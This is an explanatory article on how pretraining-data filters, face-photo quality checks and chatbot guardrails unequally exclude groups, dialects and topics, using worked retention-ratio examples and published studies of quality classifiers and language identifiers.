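# How Filters Applied Before Training and Before Use Exclude People, Dialects and Viewpoints from AI Systems

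## What an upstream filter does and how unequal rejection is counted

An upstream filter is a program that keeps or discards an item before a main AI model trains on it or processes it. The item can be a web page, a captioned image, a voice recording or a photograph of a face. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use such filters to reduce the raw web to a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns to predict words. Passport offices and border agencies use them to reject photographs that are too dark or blurred for face recognition software to compare. Companies that run chatbots often add a guardrail, a model that screens prompts or answers while the system is in use and can block a prompt before it reaches the chatbot.

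Raw web text needs filtering. Most text pipelines start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation collects. In *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture on how developers build training sets, Held describes most of a random sample from the archive as "garbage (or worse)". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), credits filtering with safer models, better performance and lower computing costs, but also reports that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics. The same filter can have both effects, and finding out how large each one is requires counting what it discards and from whom.

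### From web page to training text

Suppose a village football club posts its match reports on a small website. Common Crawl's software stores a copy of one of the pages. A developer then runs that copy through a series of filters, any of which can remove it.

The first filter is usually a blocklist, a list of words or sites whose presence alone removes an item. At this stage the program checks only the page's address. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a blocklist aimed at spam and adult sites. It removes about 1% of pages, those whose addresses contain banned words or parts of words. The club's page passes unless the name of its town happens to contain a banned string of letters. An extraction program then strips out menus, adverts and code and keeps the running text.

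The next step is language identification, the automatic detection of a text's language. A small classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1 for English, and the developer sets the minimum score for keeping it. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large multilingual web corpus, reports a cut-off of 0.65 for its English-only predecessor, FineWeb. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes a bilingual model, requires a score of more than 0.8. For Hindi, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) keeps pages that score at least 0.69. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which collects Portuguese text, runs two identifiers in sequence and sets the cut-off for the second at 0.87. A match report full of surnames and local slang might score 0.7 for English, which would meet FineWeb's cut-off but not MAP-Neo's.

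The next rules concern the form of the text. For English, *MAP-Neo* requires between 50 and 10,000 words, a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters and at least two stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). A report with only the score and eleven surnames is too short to pass. Other rules remove repetitive pages.

A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles text its builders consider good. A toxicity classifier scores the page for hate, insults, obscenity and similar content. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on a multilingual model built in Switzerland, reports removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages.

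Software also removes duplicates, at the end of some pipelines and before the quality classifier in others. *Olmo 3* discards exact copies, then near-copies, then passages that recur across pages, reducing 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Unlike the other steps, this one keeps one copy of each text. If the local paper reprinted the club's report word for word, the software removes one of the two pages and the report stays in the corpus.

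*Olmo 3* began with 252.6 billion web documents and used about 3.15 billion distinct ones, or one in eighty, in the main training run. That fraction alone is not evidence of exclusion, because length rules removed two fifths of the original documents and many of the rest were copies.

Developers run these steps in different orders, and the order affects which filter appears responsible for a loss. According to *FineWeb2*, FineWeb's developers applied an English-score cut-off of 0.65 early, and about 40% of all documents met it, so language identification removed the other 60%. *Olmo 3* uses the same cut-off near the end and records a loss of only 2.4% of the original pool. The two projects used different extraction software, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. More probably, most pages in other languages had already failed *Olmo 3*'s earlier rules, which are nominally about length,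 symbols or repetition. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) had warned that such rules can remove too much when developers carry them over from English to other languages. The order does not change the final corpus, as *Olmo 3* notes of its rules, because a document has to pass all of them, but someone reading the step-by-step tally could wrongly conclude that the language filter hardly matters.

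### Scores and thresholds

Nearly all of these steps compute a score and keep only what reaches a threshold. This is true of hand-written rules as well as classifiers. A rule that requires at least 50 words, for example, uses the word count as the score and 50 as the threshold. A blocklist is the crudest case because its score can only be 0 or 1.

A small change in a filter's threshold can greatly change how much text it removes. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested a rule that limits the share of a document's lines that can be shorter than 30 characters. Such a rule can remove song lyrics, dialogue and lists of results, which all have short lines. With a limit of 0.67, it removed 3.4% of tokens, the words and word fragments in which developers measure text. With a limit of 0.5, it removed 11.2%. Models trained on the filtered data had almost the same average benchmark accuracy, 42.65% with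 the first limit and 42.53% with the second. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to notice that the stricter limit removed about three times as much text.

Some thresholds are fixed numbers and others are ranks, like the 5% in *Apertus*. A filter that cuts by rank discards the same share of the pool however clean the pool is, and whether it keeps a given page depends on the other pages in the pool. A filter can also have two thresholds. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining, shows a set-up that accepts text with a toxicity score below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5 and sends anything in between to a language model for a further check. It advises raising the lower threshold for clinical, legal or social science material, which often discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic.

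Developers also have to decide what to do with items they know nothing about. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an attempt to respect robots.txt, a file in which site owners state which crawlers may copy their pages. Excluding sites known to object removes about 2% of MINT-1T, a large image dataset. Admitting only sites already in the developers' database of robots.txt files would discard about 96%. Almost all of the difference comes from sites missing from the database.

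Filters also differ in what happens after a low score. Hard removal deletes the item, while weighted sampling changes how often it appears in training. *Olmo 3* sorts web pages into 24 topics, ranks them by quality within each topic and repeats the best ones. In its example curve, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times, so a page in the middle stays in the data but appears far less often than one at the top. In checks on people's photographs, a low score often leads to a request to try again.

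### A face photograph at a capture check

The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, records the faces and fingerprints of foreign travellers at the external borders of the Schengen area. Such systems depend on face image quality assessment, which automatically scores whether a photograph is good enough for recognition or for an official document. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) describes how one open-source program, OFIQ, does this. The software finds the face, locates 98 key points on it, levels the eyes, and marks which regions are skin, hair, glasses or background. It measures individual properties, such as whether the mouth is closed and the expression neutral, and a neural network gives the whole image a single score. The paper's four sample faces score 84, 61, 26 and 7.

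The scale runs from 0 to 100, and the international standard behind it sets no pass mark. The *OFIQ* question-and-answer page from eu-LISA, the EU agency that operates the border databases, leaves that choice to each application. In reply to a question about skin colour, the page also acknowledges that the program's exposure measures vary between demographic groups.

A kiosk can reject a photograph without rejecting the traveller. Busch argues that people should get feedback they can act on, such as a note that they had turned their head. The UK passport service's *How to take a photo* tells applicants not to worry if it takes a few goes, and it accepts photographs that break the rules for a religious or medical reason if the applicant explains. Blanco (2021), in slides on the EU systems, describes a policy of saving the image after a certain number of attempts, whatever its quality. Under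 such a policy, some people take longer than others, but nobody is shut out.

Exclusion can also apply to just one use of a database. The Entry/Exit System, as eu-LISA (2022) described it, stores everyone's samples, but its software uses only those above a quality threshold when it searches the whole database for a match.

### What exclusion by a filter is not

A filter excludes a group when it discards that group's items at a higher rate than another's. People easily confuse this with the group being scarce in the source, the main model making errors, or a chatbot refusing to answer.

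A group can be almost absent from a corpus even without filtering, because little of its writing was collected. Ziems and colleagues point out that Common Crawl is not a random sample of the internet and leans heavily towards English, and Held tells students that web data is biased before anyone filters it. If a group wrote 1% of the crawled pages and the filter keeps the same share of every group's pages, the group will supply 1% of the corpus. Collecting more of the group's writing would raise that figure, but a gentler filter would not.

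The main model's errors are harder to separate from exclusion, because exclusion may be one of their causes. Ziems and colleagues cite a series of studies in which language models perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects, on tasks from translation to question answering. A filter that removed some of the dialect text could have contributed, but so could a scarcity of such text or something in later training. Poor answers to dialect speakers are therefore a reason to examine the filters, but not yet evidence that the filters excluded dialect text.

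When a chatbot declines a request, it has received the request and written the refusal itself. A guardrail can instead block the request before it reaches the chatbot. The user may see the same message in both cases, so anyone who counts refusals from what users see is counting chatbot refusals and guardrail blocks together.

### The rejection ratio and the retention ratio

A group's rejection rate is the share of its items that a filter discards, and its retention rate is the remaining share, which the filter keeps. Dividing one group's rate by another's gives the rejection ratio or the retention ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups have the same rate.

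An invented example shows how the ratios behave. Scores in groups A and B follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread, but B's mean is 0.3 standard deviations lower. This gap is small enough that a random item from B still scores higher than a random item from A about 42% of the time.

A filter with a threshold *t* standard deviations from A's mean discards a share Φ(*t*) of A and Φ(*t* + 0.3) of B, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the filter discards the bottom 10% of A, *t* is −1.28. The same threshold is 0.98 standard deviations below B's mean, so the filter discards 16.3% of B.

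| Threshold | A kept | B kept | Retention ratio (B ÷ A) | Rejection ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard A's bottom 10% | 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Keep A's top half | 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Keep A's top 10% | 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 1.05 |

The groups are the same in every row, but B's retention ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.57 as the threshold gets stricter. Strict thresholds magnify small differences between groups because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end, so a slight shift in the curve removes a large share of what lies past the threshold.

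The choice of ratio can hide or exaggerate the gap. In the top row, the filter rejects B's items 63% more often than A's, but B's retention rate is still 93% of A's. In the bottom row, the filter discards almost everything from both groups, so the rejection ratio is only 1.05, even though B's items are kept at little more than half the rate of A's. For a pretraining corpus, the retention ratio is usually the better guide, since the model learns from what remains. For passport photographs, the rejection ratio comes closer to measuring the harm, which falls on rejected applicants. If a study publishes both groups' actual rates, readers can calculate either ratio.

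Weighted sampling can repeat documents, so groups should be compared by the average number of times their documents are used, not just by the share kept. A simplified version of the curve in *Olmo 3*, with percentile cutoffs set on group A's documents, drops the bottom 40%, uses the top 5% seven times and uses the rest once. Group B's retention ratio is then 0.80, but when repeats are counted, B's material appears in the training data only 0.71 times as much as A's, relative to the amount each group started with.

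Retries can widen the disagreement between the two ways of judging. If 10% of A's photographs and 16.3% of B's fail at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then 0.1% of A and 0.43% of B remain rejected after three. The rejection ratio rises from 1.6 to 4.3, although very few people are still rejected. If the cause persists, as it would at a kiosk with lighting that works poorly for some faces, the same people fail each time and retries help little.

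The measured size of a removal also depends on whether documents or tokens are counted. *FLUX* (2026), on the preparation of another web corpus, reports that a minimum-length rule discarded 9.0 million documents and a rule on average word length discarded 46,097, yet each accounted for about 0.1% of the tokens. A community that writes mainly in short posts could lose most of its writing to the length rule with little change in the corpus's total token count.

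None of these figures accounts for whether an item deserved to pass. Suppose A and B contribute 100 pages each, 20 of A's and 40 of B's are spam, and the filter removes only the spam. It keeps 80 of A's pages and 60 of B's, a retention ratio of 0.75, but among the genuine pages the ratio is 1. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) uses this narrower comparison, which computer scientists call equal opportunity and which tests whether qualified members of each group pass at the same rate. Someone must then decide which job applicants or web pages are qualified, without relying on the score being tested.

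### Filters in a chain

A page must pass every filter to be kept, so gaps between groups compound. Suppose three filters use different scores, each with the same 0.3 gap, and each filter applies a different threshold from the table. If passing one filter is independent of passing the others within each group, then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%, of A's pages remain, compared with 0.837 × 0.382 × 0.057, or 1.8%, of B's. The overall retention ratio is the product of the three separate ratios, 0.93 × 0.76 × 0.57, or about 0.40.

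Real filters are seldom independent. *CORTEX* (2026) describes another system for organising web text, which applies three language checks in a row: a quick one during extraction, then a classifier, and finally a quality score that marks down text outside the target language. If one check misclassifies a page, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, all three filters in the example would use the same score, so the strictest threshold alone would determine what passes, and the overall ratio would be 0.57 instead of 0.40.

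Dependence between the filters can also differ between groups, and then the separate ratios are a poor guide to the overall ratio. Suppose two filters each keep 50% of group A's pages and 40% of group B's, so each has a retention ratio of 0.8. In group A the filters are independent, so 25% of pages survive both. If both filters keep the same 40% of B's pages, the overall ratio is 1.6. If no B page passes both filters, the overall ratio is 0. Testing each filter separately on the full pool gives the same results in both cases.

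The retention ratio at each step is the share of B's remaining pages that pass, divided by the same share for A. Multiplying these ratios across steps always gives the overall ratio. Bower and colleagues prove a rule of this form for hiring. In their example, a company receives 90 applications from a majority group and 10 from a minority, interviews 20 people and hires two. If it interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, then hires minority interviewees at a third of the majority's rate, the two groups have equal chances of being hired.

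The proof assumes that every stage serves the same final goal, which Bower and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. Someone who would do the job well may have a poor CV because nobody showed them how to write one. An interview stage that is fair to people with good CVs can then be unfair to people who would be good workers. Similarly, a web page may be worth learning from but score badly on language identification.

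In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) reach a more pessimistic result for a different standard, which requires that similar people be treated similarly. When later decisions depend on who else remains, even a two-stage pipeline can be arbitrarily unfair, and naive audits fail to detect the unfairness. Filters that cut by rank have this dependence because a page's rank depends on which pages earlier filters removed.

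A later stage cannot always repair an early loss. Bower and colleagues observe that if only one or two minority candidates reach the interview, the company can hire at most those one or two. A developer who finds that some group's writing has become scarce can repeat the remaining pages, much as *Olmo 3* repeats its highest-scoring ones. The rest of the group's writing is in the removed set, which is everything the filters have discarded, and it stays out of the model unless someone has kept that set and goes back to look through it.

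## What counts as "quality" in text chosen for training

Filters may remove a page because it is spam, is in the wrong language, or fails a test of "quality". Developers use "quality" in at least four senses. A page may count as good if it is free of clutter, if it resembles a reference corpus, if it would be useful in a school, or if models trained on similar pages do better on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities. A tidy, well-written family holiday newsletter might pass only the first of these tests.

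Papers often leave "quality" undefined. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) notes that two influential papers, including the one on OpenAI's GPT-3, give Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text without defining the term. The label can also change with the purpose. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) uses FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages in English, as high-quality text in one experiment but labels it low-quality in another, because the test there includes Chinese topics that the corpus covers less well.

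### Freedom from clutter

The best-known rules against clutter come from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists them. They include limits on page length, word length and stop words like those in *MAP-Neo*, though a page can have up to 100,000 words. More than 80% of the words must contain a letter. Fewer than 90% of the lines can start with a bullet point, and fewer than 30% can end in an ellipsis. The number of hash signs and ellipses must be less than a tenth of the number of words. Other rules limit repetition. For example, a page fails if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates.

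None of these rules refers to a page's subject, but they affect some subjects much more than others. When Lucy and colleagues applied them to millions of websites, the length rule caught 20% of pages, the repetition rules 13% and the stop-word rule 10%. No other rule caught more than 4%. A portfolio of drawings with forty words of captions fails for length, however good the captions are. The rules removed 38% of illustrators' pages and 16% of counsellors'.

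Developers still use such rules, usually ahead of a quality classifier, as *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes for a Turkish language model.

### Resemblance to a reference corpus

GPT-3, released in 2020, made the quality classifier a standard tool. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt its filter from the published description. For their reference corpora, they took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of e-books, and OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For contrast, they took 240 million words of randomly chosen text from Common Crawl.

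They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. It gives every word or short phrase a weight, positive if it is typical of the reference corpora and negative if it is typical of the random web. The weights of everything on a page, plus a constant, add up to *z*, and the page's score is 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which always lies between 0 and 1. A page with a *z* of 0 scores 0.5, and one with a *z* of 1 scores 0.73. The rebuilt classifier sorted 92% of unseen documents correctly. GPT-3's developers sampled pages at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance of selection, rather than applying a single threshold.

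Any unusual feature of the reference corpora therefore becomes part of the definition of quality. In OpenWebText, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the most common sites are large British and American news outlets. Gururangan and colleagues also cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban.

High scores do not simply mean close resemblance, however. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out what an ideal classifier of this kind computes. Let *p*(ref) be the probability of drawing a given document from the reference corpus and *p*(web) the probability of drawing it from the web. With equal amounts of training text from each, the score is

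*s* = *p*(ref) / (*p*(ref) + *p*(web)).

Suppose one kind of page makes up 0.1% of the reference corpus and 0.01% of the web. It scores 0.91. Another kind makes up 0.2% of both and scores only 0.5, although it is twice as common in the reference corpus as the first. Everyday writing can score badly just because the web has so much of it.

A perplexity filter scores a page by how badly a language model predicts its words, without a comparison with the web. CCNet, a text pipeline from 2020, uses a simple language model trained on Wikipedia to estimate the probability of each word from the four words before it. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse of those probabilities across the page. A perplexity of 300 means that the model predicts the page about as badly as if it were guessing among 300 equally likely words each time. Developers rank pages by perplexity and usually keep the third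 or two thirds with the lowest scores.

The two methods can rate text differently even when both use Wikipedia as their example of good text. Lucy and colleagues ranked 50 topics by their average score under each method, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38. The perplexity ranking correlated much more strongly, at 0.86, with the ranking from a program for detecting English.

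### Whose school newspapers score well

Gururangan and colleagues ran their replica of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools to find out whose writing the filter scores highly. School newspapers are much the same in genre everywhere, and researchers can use a school's address to link it to census data.

Topic made a large difference to the quality score. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than articles of the same length about food. Articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "you" or another first- or second-person pronoun scored 5 points lower than those that didn't, and articles scored 9 points higher for each doubling in length.

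The demographic effects were smaller. Gururangan and colleagues related the average scores of 968 schools to several local characteristics at once. A one-point higher average was associated with a county population 14 percentage points more urban, a share of adults with degrees 17 percentage points higher, a doubling of home values, or a school four times as large. Public schools scored 1.5 points above private ones, which does not fit a simple preference for privilege. Before any controls, scores were also lower where the local Republican vote was higher, with a correlation of −0.33, but rural areas had lower scores too.

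Small effects can add up. By these coefficients, a school in a wholly urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, would average about 12 points more than a school of the same size in a wholly rural county, where 20% of adults have degrees and homes cost $100,000. Even so, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The study also measured scores, not removals, and because GPT-3's developers sampled pages at random, a 12-point gap does not convert directly into a retention ratio.

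Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter's scores mostly did not follow other standards of good writing. This counts against the defence that the filter favours schools with more money because they produce better journalism. About 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones had nearly the same distribution of scores. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than a collection of self-published novels. In 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiner's grade was only 0.12. The essay question made far more difference to the score. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate products' quality scored 67 points above those on the baseline question.

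The defence fails if "better" means more accurate or more accomplished, but it could still hold if "better" means more useful for training a model, which these comparisons did not test. Newer corpora are mostly filtered with other classifiers.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

Lucy and colleagues looked beyond GPT-3's filter and school newspapers, testing ten filters on a wider range of websites. They collected 10.3 million sites from Common Crawl that had an "about" page, where the owner describes themselves or their business. They used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and country, and whether the owner was a person or an organization. They then ran the filters on another page picked at random from the same site.

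Four of the filters, including the GPT-3 replica, were quality classifiers that differed only in their reference corpora. The others were the Wikipedia perplexity filter, the Gopher rules and four language identifiers (fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect). For most of the filters that give scores, Lucy and colleagues compared a strict threshold, which keeps only the top 10% of pages, with a lenient one, which removes only the bottom 10%.

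Topic was the strongest factor, especially for the quality classifiers. If topic made no difference, the strict threshold would keep 10% of pages on every topic. At that threshold, the GPT-3 replica kept 27% of pages from news and media sites, and the classifier that used only Wikipedia as its reference corpus kept 26% of pages about research and universities. The Wikipedia classifier's lenient threshold removed 22% of pages about cleaning and repair services. The Gopher rules removed 47% of fashion pages and 19% of legal ones. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from the lowest-scoring topics and found lists of product names and specifications, probably written to go with pictures.

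Because people write about their work, a filter that favors certain topics also favors certain occupations. The classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its reference corpus kept 43% of game developers' pages at the strict threshold and removed 31% of home inspectors' pages at the lenient one. All four quality classifiers and the perplexity filter gave lower scores to less prestigious occupations, a link that was small but statistically significant. Pay was significantly linked to the results of only two filters, perplexity and the Gopher rules.

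Filters that select mainly by topic can still exclude people. Topic outweighs the other factors when all are in the same regression, but that comparison only tests whether two people writing about the same thing get the same score. A home inspector whose site is about home inspection loses the page even if the filter rejects it only for its topic. Raw rates, not adjusted for topic, are therefore the right measure of how much of a group's writing disappears. Adjusting for topic helps determine whether the filter penalizes the way the group writes.

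#### Individuals and organizations

Individuals owned 25% of the websites, and at the strict threshold their share of the remaining pages rose under every filter in the table. The retention ratios can be calculated from those shares. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favor organizations instead, since organizations can pay for editing.

| Filter, keeping the top 10% of pages | Individuals' share after filtering | Retention ratio (individuals ÷ organizations) |
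|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 replica | 37.0% | 1.76 |
| Classifier, pages linked from Reddit | 34.5% | 1.58 |
| Classifier, Wikipedia | 30.3% | 1.30 |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia | 27.6% | 1.14 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 30.3% | 1.30 |
| fastText, English score | 41.7% | 2.15 |
| CLD3, English score | 26.4% | 1.08 |

The Gopher rules likewise removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations'. Organizations did worse partly because many of their sites are shops, which score badly. But individuals' pages also scored higher within most topics under every scoring filter except the classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

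These results suggest that quality filters do not generally discard amateurs' writing in favour of professionals'. They are compatible with the school study, which compared amateurs with one another. A filter may score a personal blog above a catalogue of office chairs but below a blog from a richer neighbourhood.

#### Countries and language identification

CLD2 removed pages tied to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages tied to Northern Europe. The shares of pages it kept differ much less in relative terms, because it removed only 5.2% of all pages. For example, if it removed 5% of Northern European pages, it would have removed 12% of East Asian ones. It would then have kept 95% and 88%, a ratio of 0.93. Under the Gopher rules, the two rates were 26% and 31%.

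Some of the difference comes from topic. About 29% of the East Asian sites fell into a single cluster about equipment and production, which most filters score low. Lucy and colleagues also read paragraphs that the identifiers had marked as not English. Some were in English but full of the names of products, people and places. Others were in Chinese or another language, on pages that gave the same content in two languages or mixed languages. The identifiers scored each page as a whole, so a paragraph of Chinese could lower the score given to the English beside it. With topic and length held constant, Asia still had the lowest English scores of any continent under all four identifiers.

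The loss may be larger than the study could measure, because Lucy and colleagues started from pages that fastText had scored above 0.5 for English. English pages with lower scores never entered the sample.

National income did not explain the pattern. Among countries with at least 500 websites, scores from three filters correlated weakly with gross domestic product, but no filter had a significant correlation once China was excluded. China has a large economy and was often the most heavily filtered country. Scores also overlapped considerably between countries where English is the main language and other countries.

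This is good evidence against a general bias towards text from rich countries, at least among websites in English. It does not rule out differences within countries, such as between US neighbourhoods. A poorer country's English-language sites may also not represent most of its people. Travel and tours was the most common topic for sites tied to Northern Africa, and Lucy and colleagues suggest that such sites may be written for outsiders.

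### Educational value

The newer classifiers behind most open English corpora date from 2024, too late for either study to cover. One of them, FineWeb-Edu's, selects web pages that it rates as educational. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how it was built. A large language model, Llama 3, scores a sample of web pages from 0 to 5, adding points as a page meets successive criteria for use in teaching. Running Llama 3 on the whole web would cost too much, so the developers train a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to copy its ratings. The small model takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of print. It scores every web page, and the usual threshold for keeping one is 3.

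DataComp-LM (DCLM) returns to the older method but uses different examples of good text. Its reference corpus combines OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, with highly upvoted posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers train a fast word-based classifier to distinguish these texts from ordinary web pages, then keep roughly the top-scoring 10% of pages. The classifier is likely to score a page that explains something in answer to a question higher than a diary entry.

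Developers in 2026 often reuse these choices without repeating the work. *OPEN-1B* (2026), on a model whose training run is open to inspection, reports that web pages make up about 80% of the training text. The developers took these pages from DCLM's corpus and FineWeb-Edu, and added only a minimum educational score of 3 to the existing filtering. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) takes 4.28 trillion tokens from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus. NVIDIA combined several classifiers that score pages for educational value and how informative they are, and sorted the pages into five tiers.

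Tiers make it easier to recover text that a single threshold would have discarded. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA had earlier rewritten only top-tier pages to make additional training text. Rewriting pages from the next tier down as well produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. However, if a popular classifier systematically underrates some kind of writing, every model built on its output is trained on too little of that writing.

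### The same pages in Wikipedia style

A low score for a group's pages usually doesn't show whether the cause is their content or their writing style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried to separate the two by having a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two NVIDIA classifiers, one trained on ratings from the language model Mixtral and the other on ratings from Nemotron.

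| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Rewritten pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% (about 7% in the abstract) |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give 6% and assign the figure above 7% to the Mixtral-based classifier. Either way, between 5% and a little over 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or less to a pass, which is a large change for a filter that rejects most of what it scores. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined separately.

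Some of the problem lies in the ratings that the small model copies. Student volunteers scored 100 pages by the same criteria as the large language model and gave 0.77 points less on average. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

The experiment is strong evidence that presentation affects the score, but weaker evidence that the change in score is unjustified. A model that reorganizes a muddled page may make the page easier to learn from, and a classifier for educational value should then score it higher. The rewriting may also have added or lost information, and nobody could check 100,000 pages by hand to rule that out.

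The experiment did not test dialect. Wikipedia style differs from ordinary web writing in many ways, including headings, sentence length, tone and grammar, so the averages don't show how much of the gain came from standard grammar and how much from a tidy first paragraph. A direct test would compare scores for equally tidy versions of the same text in African American Language (AAL) and in standard English. The share of AAL in FineWeb-Edu cannot replace that test, because AAL may have been scarce before the classifier ran.

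### Usefulness for benchmark scores

A developer can keep whatever text improves the finished model instead of deciding what good text looks like. According to *daVinci-LLM*, Nemotron-CC's five tiers reflect how well models did on test tasks after training on each kind of page. *MiniCPM4* (2025) applies the idea earlier, to the examples used to train a classifier. Its developers reasoned that text which improves a language model should also be a good example of quality.

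Even classifiers that select text for its resemblance to a reference corpus may seem successful because of the benchmarks used to test them. Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a large web corpus this way, using several reference corpora, and trained small models on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the selection became stricter. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference corpus, the models should also have become better at predicting that corpus. They improved at first, but became worse as the filtering became stricter. With two of the reference corpora, they ended up worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

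Because the scores are based on a ratio, a strict threshold selects pages that are unlike the ordinary web, and these resemble only the part of the reference corpus that is also unlike it. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one reference corpus into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth and steadily improved prediction of the top tenth, which was also the closest to the benchmark questions. So the filter raises benchmark scores by concentrating on a particular kind of text and neglecting more ordinary text that its builders had also chosen as good.

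Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure quality in general. If they did, training on better text should improve a model's performance even on worse text, because clean examples are easier to learn from. The researchers found this pattern when they lowered quality artificially by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when they used the classifier's scores. They conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of style and subject, and recommend using classifiers to remove bad text on a large scale instead of selecting a tiny "golden" set.

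The benefit is still real, because a model that answers more science questions correctly is better at something people want. But the finding makes higher benchmark scores after filtering weaker evidence that the removed text was bad.

Developers sometimes find that their filters have removed text they consider good. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a check on useful factual pages among the top five search results. About 35% were in the final training data, 24% had been in the raw corpus but were discarded by the filters, and the crawl had missed the other 41%. The filters had therefore discarded about two in five of the useful pages the developers had collected. Restoring documents that a small classifier had rejected gave the most consistent benchmark gains. Running the larger classifier on everything was impractical because it would have taken more than 200,000 hours of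 processor time. The developers replaced the old filters with a series of lenient ones that need little computation, followed by stricter ones, which keeps about 95% of the relevant documents.

### English judgements in other languages

Most languages have too little trusted text to train their own quality classifier, so researchers have started to use quality judgements from English and other well-supported languages. They usually do this with a multilingual embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings, whatever their language. Seto and colleagues trained a classifier on these numbers using only DCLM's English examples, then used it to select French, German and Chinese text. Models trained on the selected text did 2 to 4% better than models trained on unselected text in the same language.

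In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French. Its ranking of French pages had a correlation of 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. Both classifiers may have learned something general about informative writing, or they may just as well have learned the formatting of Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer datasets, which is much the same in every language. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell which, but the Wikipedia-style experiment makes formatting a serious possibility.

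The same study suggests that a threshold borrowed from earlier work can be too strict. When Turki and colleagues kept 15% of French text instead of 10%, average accuracy rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. Accuracy on INCLUDE, a test with questions specific to countries and regions, rose from 42.2% to 47.3%. Changing only the random sample used to train the classifier could shift the French average by 0.8 points, so the 1.5-point gain in that average is probably real but not certain.

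In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to more than 100 languages. They translated about five million pages into English and scored the translations with the English classifiers. They then trained a small model to predict those scores from the original text, so new pages can be scored without translation.

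They looked for a loss of regional or cultural knowledge and found none. On INCLUDE, their largest models scored 38.2% and 38.6% with the two adapted classifiers, and 38.0% without any quality classifier. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, the score was 61.6% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, 61.4% with a classifier trained on examples in many languages, and 59.3% with a version trained only on English pages. By country, the adapted classifier did better on China and Brazil and worse on Japan and France.

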